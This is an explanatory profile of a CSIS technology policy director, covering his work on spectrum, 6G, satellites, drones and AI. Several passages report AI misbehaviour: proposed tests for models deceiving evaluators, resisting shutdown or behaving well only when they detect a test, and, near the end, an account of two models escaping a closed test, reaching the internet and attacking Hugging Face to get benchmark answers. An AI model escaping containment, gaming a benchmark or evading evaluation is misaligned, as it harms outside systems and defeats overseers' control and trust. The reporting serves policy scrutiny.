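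In July 2026, the program published *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report on AI and hacking. Williams and Carol Kuntz, a non-resident fellow, wrote it and thanked Pearl and others for feedback. It is weak evidence of Pearl's own views on regulating AI. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the report, and Google staff were among those who gave feedback. Google develops some of the models that the report would have the government review.

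Kuntz and Williams were responding to models released to selected users in spring 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos, that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, but if they keep checking and patching at human speed, attackers with similar models will exploit the flaws first. Kuntz and Williams expected China to have such models within a year, if it did not have them already.

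They wanted organisations to use the best available models to find and patch flaws within months, and then to install AI systems that watch for attacks continuously. They also wanted Congress to help pay for this at small businesses, at water and power utilities, and for volunteers who maintain free software, because these groups often lack the money or expertise. They recommended that the government set minimum security requirements for the software it buys and apply them to its contractors. They also proposed a new research centre that would collect reports of breaches and publish the trends every quarter.

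The report's most direct proposal on AI governance is for the government to review frontier models, the most capable ones, before their release. Kuntz and Williams endorsed the 30-day period in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 and would make the review compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They reason that a model's overall ability improves fairly predictably with more computing power and data, but particular skills can jump without warning. Testers would look for sharp increases in 10 to 15 dangerous abilities, such as carrying out an entire cyberattack or designing a lethal pathogen. They would also test for 10 to 15 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown.

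The government could delay a release beyond 30 days only in unusual cases. After release, academics and nonprofits would join a broader, less formal review, and a new organisation would get protected access to the models' training data and internal parameters. Kuntz and Williams also opposed letting intelligence agencies keep newly found software flaws secret for their own use, because a rival's model might find the same flaws within months.

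Thirty days would give testers little time to catch a model that behaves well only because it detects the test, a problem the report describes. A review tied to public release would also come too late to prevent any harm the model did while its developer used it internally.

The Wadhwani AI Center, directed by Aalok Mehta, does most of CSIS's work on governing frontier AI. It is separate from Pearl's program but in the same department. Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026) examines a cyber incident in which AI agents escaped their limits, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He found serious weaknesses in both the leading laboratories' security and the rules that govern them. The two units' subjects overlap, as the proposal for model reviews shows, but Pearl mostly approaches AI through the networks, data centres and security it depends on.

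### The 6G meeting

On 29 July 2026, CSIS hosted a meeting on 6G with the Commerce Department for industry leaders and representatives of 25 governments, 15 more than had signed the 2024 statement on 6G principles. The German ambassador, Jens Hanefeld, helped open the meeting with Deputy Commerce Secretary Paul Dabbar and Arielle Roth, the assistant secretary for communications.

According to CSIS's *An International Call to Action on 6G* (2026), participants discussed why 6G will matter for AI, critical infrastructure and manufacturing, and why the United States cannot build the necessary industry alone. CSIS lists Pearl as the contact for its webcast about the meeting. The event shows that the program can work closely with the Trump administration on a subject Pearl handled under Biden. Attending committed governments to less than signing a joint statement would have, so the larger number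 of governments attending does not by itself mean wider agreement.

### A second post at a law firm

Less than four months after joining CSIS, Pearl also took a post at Jenner & Block, which announced it on 7 May 2025 (*Former White House National Security Council Emerging Technologies Director and Special Advisor*, 2025). He is Of Counsel in the Washington office, a title firms generally give to experienced lawyers who are neither partners nor associates. He belongs to the firm's communications, internet and technology practice and its critical and emerging technologies practice.

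According to his Jenner & Block profile, he advises clients on telecoms policy, spectrum management, cloud computing and data centres, and the regulation of emerging technology. He also covers these subjects at CSIS. A mobile operator or satellite company could gain or lose billions of dollars from the spectrum policies he discusses in public. The firm does not name his clients, so outsiders cannot check whether any has a stake in a particular article or event.

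His CSIS profile does not mention the law firm, where he advises companies on the same subjects he covers at CSIS, and the firm's profile does not mention CSIS. Neither profile cites a disclosure rule or explains how he handles possible conflicts between the two jobs. These omissions do not show that a client has influenced his research.

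## Testimony and publications on spectrum, 6G and AI

Pearl made his fullest public argument in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 19 February 2025, four weeks after CSIS named him director. He spoke for himself, because CSIS takes no policy positions. His later articles on 6G and AI build on that testimony.

### The case he put to the Senate

Pearl began by saying that China has spent tens of billions of dollars subsidising Huawei to destroy its foreign competitors. He wanted Washington to release more spectrum and let companies compete to use it, rather than pick a company and subsidise it as China had.

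Pearl credited auctions with much of the American lead in wireless. They had raised more than $233 billion since 1994 and had cost less than 1 percent of that to run. His main example was the 700 megahertz band, which let operators cover wide areas. The United States auctioned it in 2008, before any other country, and then built 4G networks quickly. He told the senators that this played a decisive role in making American companies such as Uber, Lyft and Airbnb the leaders in mobile apps. Fast networks surely helped them grow. But Uber and Airbnb both started before Verizon switched on its 4G network in late 2010, and the two main smartphone operating systems were also American, so it is hard to say how much spectrum policy contributed.

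Several of his economic figures come from organisations with a stake in the subject. He took the $600 billion that operators invested between 1985 and 2020 from a consultants' report on the website of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. The estimate that unlicensed spectrum is worth nearly $100 billion a year comes from the Consumer Technology Association, which represents makers of electronic devices. He cited a press release for the claim that wireless networks support 20 million jobs. That would be roughly one in eight American jobs, so the figure must include many people who only use phones at work. The auction revenue is much firmer evidence because the Treasury actually received the money.

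Congress let the FCC's auction authority expire in March 2023, while other countries were building networks in mid-band frequencies that the United States had not released. Pearl singled out the lower 3 gigahertz band. He saw little logic in withholding it in the United States when allies already ran 5G in that band alongside many of the same American military systems.

Pearl responded that the military should keep its capabilities but not necessarily its present frequencies. AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar to give early warning and direct air battles, entered service in 1977. The Pentagon plans to upgrade it anyway, and Pearl argued that a new radar could perform better and use spectrum more efficiently. He also saw no need for further legal protection, because a law from 2000 already prevents the Defense Department from giving up frequencies unless the defense secretary and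 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs certify that replacement spectrum will preserve essential capabilities.

Pearl added that the armed forces need a strong commercial wireless industry. In the 1960s they bought every integrated circuit that American companies made, but by the 2020s their share of the market was 2 percent. They no longer buy enough to steer such industries, so they have to adapt products developed for other customers. Ukraine's forces, for example, use ordinary smartphones to gather warnings of drone attacks and locate enemy positions.

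Pearl discussed AI in only one paragraph of the testimony. He expected AI assistants and photo-editing tools to send much more data from phones to the network (the uplink). He warned that without more spectrum for that traffic, American companies could lose control of AI.

### What Congress enacted

Congress enacted Pearl's first request and much of his second in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025. The conservative think tank American Compass (2026) called the law's spectrum provisions the most important in years.

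| Pearl's request to Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Restore the FCC's auction authority | Restored in July 2025 |
| Set targets and deadlines for both high-power and low-power use | At least 800 megahertz by 2034, including at least 500 from federal users, but only for licensed use |
| Let the FCC and NTIA choose the bands | Congress ruled out 3.1–3.45 and 7.4–8.4 gigahertz |
| Raise the head of NTIA to under secretary | Still an assistant secretary in July 2026 |

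The outcome in the third row was a defeat for him, because the excluded bands include the lower 3 gigahertz band, which he had used to show that the United States was falling behind. The outcomes in the first two rows are weak evidence of his influence, since James Lewis, his predecessor at CSIS, had asked for renewed auctions a year earlier and the wireless industry wanted them too.

The FCC has moved quickly on the first auction, but the upper C-band will supply only a fifth of the 800 megahertz. In *Getting One Big Beautiful Spectrum Pipeline by 2028*, Thayer called the auction an important step but argued that Congress's goals require more. The auctioned spectrum will come from satellite companies, so none of it will count towards the 500 megahertz that must come from federal agencies.

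In a December 2025 memorandum, Trump called 6G "foundational to the national security" of the United States and linked it to AI adoption. NTIA's study of 7.125 to 7.4 gigahertz, due this month, will be an early test of whether agencies give up frequencies they now use. American Compass considers the law inadequate and wants more spectrum released sooner than it requires.

Pearl also wants a faster schedule, with most of the 800 megahertz open by January 2030, when he expects Europe, India and China to be deploying 6G. Even the spectrum in the first auction, the upper C-band, will not be in service by then, because the wait for new altimeters lasts until the end of 2030.

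### From spectrum to AI

The single paragraph on AI became the main argument of three later CSIS articles. Pearl and Taylar Rajic, his colleague at the program, published *Spectrum, 6G, and the Future of AI Leadership* on 6 May 2026. The other two are harder to date. Pearl wrote *6G and AI* after July 2025, since he praises the administration's AI Action Plan of that month, and it appeared before May 2026. He wrote *Why the Administration Needs to Deliver on Spectrum* with Grace Koh, an executive at the network equipment company Ciena. It followed the July 2025 law and came out either before 6 May 2026 or between mid-August and early September. Neither article mentions the December memorandum, which weakly suggests that both came before it.

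Koh and Pearl argue that the contest with China will depend on how well each country uses AI in farming, factories, transport and defence, not only on which has the best models. Drones, vehicles and robots do that work away from data centres, so they need wireless networks, which in turn need mid-band spectrum. Federal agencies hold much of that spectrum. In *Tech Edge*, a CSIS playbook for technology policy, Featherston (2026) likewise argues that no single breakthrough will win the technology race.

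In *6G and AI*, Pearl writes that networks today mainly serve phones and tablets. He expects them to serve many more edge devices, including industrial robots, sensors and smart glasses, each with different needs. The networks may also run AI models. Operators build networks for the busiest hours, so much of their equipment has spare capacity at other times. Pearl suggests using that capacity for AI computing close to the devices. But people and businesses may want AI most during the same busy hours, when the network has the least capacity to spare.

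6G networks should also be able to sense their surroundings by analysing how radio signals reflect off objects. Pearl lists uses including detecting hostile drones, finding people under rubble and monitoring health. Such a network can also track people who carry no device, a privacy problem the article does not discuss.

He concludes that the government should include telecoms companies in its effort to export American AI, and should avoid immigration policies that make it harder to recruit skilled people. He says it should also help the United States and its allies compete in as many kinds of edge device as possible, because a country that dominates the devices could gain control over the AI that runs on them. More spectrum would do little to reduce that risk, because a Chinese drone can use an American network as well as an American drone can, unless the government bans it.

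In the May 2026 article, Rajic and Pearl cite Huawei as a warning, writing that China released mid-band spectrum faster than the United States during the 5G rollout and that Chinese equipment spread around the world as a result. Pearl had given the Senate a different cause, Chinese subsidies, which would need a different remedy. Earlier American auctions would have enlarged the market for Huawei's rivals, but the main ones, Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, are not American, and larger sales in the United States would not have removed the advantage that subsidies gave Huawei elsewhere.

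### The military's objections

Pearl's distinction between capabilities and frequencies is sound in principle, but acting on it is expensive. Engineers design a radar's antenna, transmitter and filters for a particular band, so moving it usually means rebuilding or replacing it. Physics also limits the choice of new band, since higher frequencies lose more energy in rain and lower ones need a larger antenna to locate a target equally well.

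Jamming is another reason the military wants wide bands of spectrum. A radar that can jump around a wide band is harder to blind than one confined to a narrow band, because an enemy has to spread its jamming power thinly. Testimony on military spectrum in Senate Commerce Committee records cites research on Russia's jamming of American guided bombs.

Pearl asked Congress to let the fund that reimburses agencies for moving to other frequencies also pay for better equipment than they have now. This would give the Pentagon an incentive to move. The approach works best for systems like AWACS that are due for an upgrade anyway. But the military has many other mid-band radars, and Pearl did not estimate how much replacing them would cost or how long it would take.

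The comparison with allies has a similar weakness. It shows that 5G and American radars can operate in the same country, but the United States has far more radars at home, where its forces also test and train. The 2000 law that Pearl cited as a safeguard also lets the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs block the transfers he wants.

Pearl has become more critical of the agencies since his testimony, in which he praised their engineers and blamed political interference for delays. In their CSIS article, he and Koh describe resistance from the agencies as the biggest barrier. They argue that some agencies have created separate spectrum offices whose staff prove their worth by defending the agency's frequencies. They suggest that the White House close some of these offices and consider concentrating the expertise in NTIA and the FCC. They would keep the engineers who run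 each agency's wireless systems, and they praise the Pentagon's FutureG Office for working with industry.

The proposal might well shorten disputes, but in the altimeter case the aviation regulator understood a danger that the FCC had underestimated. If agencies lose the staff who study other users' plans, NTIA and the FCC may learn of such problems too late.

Koh and Pearl also suggest that agencies could sometimes replace radio links with optical fibre. That is a reasonable way to free spectrum, although Koh's employer, Ciena, sells equipment that sends data over fibre.

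### Wi-Fi and shared bands

Pearl praised unlicensed spectrum at length to the Senate and asked for targets that would include it, but his articles on AI focus on licensed mid-band spectrum in large, unbroken blocks. A mobile network's capacity grows roughly in proportion to the width of its channels, and one wide block is simpler to use than several scattered ones.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a generally pro-market research group, warns against judging spectrum policy by auction revenue alone. It wants a balance of licensed, unlicensed, shared and satellite spectrum. Wi-Fi carries much of the traffic from devices used indoors, and sharing can open bands that the government cannot fully clear.

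This matters for Pearl's own examples, because many industrial robots never leave the factory and people will often wear smart glasses at home or in an office, where Wi-Fi or a private network can serve them. Drones, vehicles and farm machines are better examples of devices that need a licensed network covering a wide area. Sharing could also help with the bands that Congress excluded, since it would not require the military to leave. The centre blames delays on the division of authority between the FCC and NTIA, whereas Pearl mainly blames resistance from the other agencies that use spectrum.

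### Whether AI is filling the networks

The argument's most doubtful claim is that AI will greatly increase mobile traffic. None of the three articles measures AI traffic or forecasts its growth in numbers. Chatbots add very little, because a thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes of text, while a minute of good-quality video is nearly 40 megabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. AI will strain mobile networks only if many devices send video or other sensor data to distant computers for much of the day.

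In CSIS's May 2026 article, Rajic and Pearl expect that shift from text to cameras and machines. But they also explain that drones and robots need nearly instant responses, and that running AI on the device is the fastest way to get them. A self-driving car, for instance, has to brake even where there is no signal. The machines that most need speed therefore have the strongest reason not to depend on a network. Limited batteries and computing power will still force some of the work off the device, and how much will depend on how quickly chips improve. Rajic and Pearl also cite AI training as a reason for more spectrum, but this is unconvincing because developers train large models in data centres connected by fibre.

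Operators also have alternatives to new spectrum. They can build more towers, although that usually costs more. In many mid-band networks, uploads and downloads take turns on the same frequencies, and operators give most of the time to downloads. They could give uploads more time, leaving less for downloads, if neighbouring networks did the same.

AI may also make existing spectrum go further. Ajit Pai, a former FCC chairman who now heads CTIA, collected examples in *The Big Lesson from Barcelona is AI and Wireless Are Converging*. AT&T's chief executive cited a nearly 40 percent improvement in "efficiency and effectiveness", though it is unclear what he was measuring. Pai still expects demand to grow faster and considers these efficiency gains essential to meeting it.

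There is still a good case for preparing early as a precaution against uncertain demand, because clearing a band takes years and a government that waits for congestion will act too late. But this doesn't support Pearl and Rajic's stronger claim that spectrum policy increasingly resembles AI policy.

### Satellites and drones

Pearl has also argued for looser rules on satellites. He and Clayton Swope of CSIS's Aerospace Security Project wrote *Modernizing Satellite Spectrum Rules Is Key to U.S. Space Leadership*, which CSIS published on 30 July 2025. Older communications satellites stay above one point on the equator, about 35,786 kilometres up. Newer constellations fly much lower and move across the sky. To protect the older systems, regulators limit the combined power that a constellation may deliver to those systems' receivers, a measure known as equivalent power flux density.

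Swope and Pearl wanted the FCC to relax these limits, which date from around 2000. Modern satellites can adjust their signals to cope with interference, and higher limits would let each low-flying satellite serve more customers. American operators could use the extra revenue to compete with Chinese constellations abroad. The article overstates its case by claiming that the change would have no impact on the older systems, whose operators had opposed even studying it.

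The FCC scheduled the change for its meeting on 30 April 2026, according to CSIS's *Unleashing Market Forces for Spectrum Use in Space* (2026). In *The FCC Lets Satellite Innovation Breathe*, Stout and Calabrese welcomed the FCC's approach and cited its estimate that new limits could raise satellite broadband capacity as much as sevenfold.

On 18 August 2026 CSIS published *Beyond Line of Sight*, by Pearl and Kuhu Badgi, the program's coordinator. They support Part 108, a proposed aviation rule that would let qualified operators routinely fly drones farther than they can see. Operators currently need a waiver for each case. Their example is Hurricane Helene in 2024, when washed-out roads cut off communities in North Carolina and rescuers used drones to look for survivors.

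### AI policy, the press and AI safety

Pearl's most direct comment on general AI policy is in CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), a set of responses to the AI Action Plan. He observed that China was the main reason for the plan, although the documents barely mention it. He thought success would depend on whether a capable White House team could bring agencies together and make lasting decisions, and less on whether that team sat in the National Security Council. He was open to both regulation and deregulation, "depending on what is called for".

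He also made the infrastructure argument to the wireless industry. WIA quoted him as saying that inference, the running of a trained model, takes place in infrastructure, and that this could give the United States an advantage in applications that need quick responses. He joined an FCC official and representatives of Qualcomm and the tower company SBA on a panel at WIA's event *Wireless Infrastructure is AI Infrastructure*. Tower companies would profit if policymakers accepted the claim in the event's title. CSIS also lists press articles that cite him on Silicon Valley's fear of falling behind in AI (CNN), the G7's dependence on American AI (*Fortune*), and hackers linked to China (CNBC).

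Pearl has no known published position on AI safety, losing control of AI systems or regulating frontier models. He has discussed these subjects in public at least once, on a 24 August 2026 panel about AI agents that escape their test environments. CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026) recounts how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test in July 2026, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a hacking benchmark. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents.

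CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* lists the panel's topics as incident reporting, the incentives of AI laboratories and liability for crimes that agents commit, but does not record who argued what. LawAI (2026), the institute that co-hosted the event, quoted only its own Mackenzie Arnold, who called for mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate serious cases.
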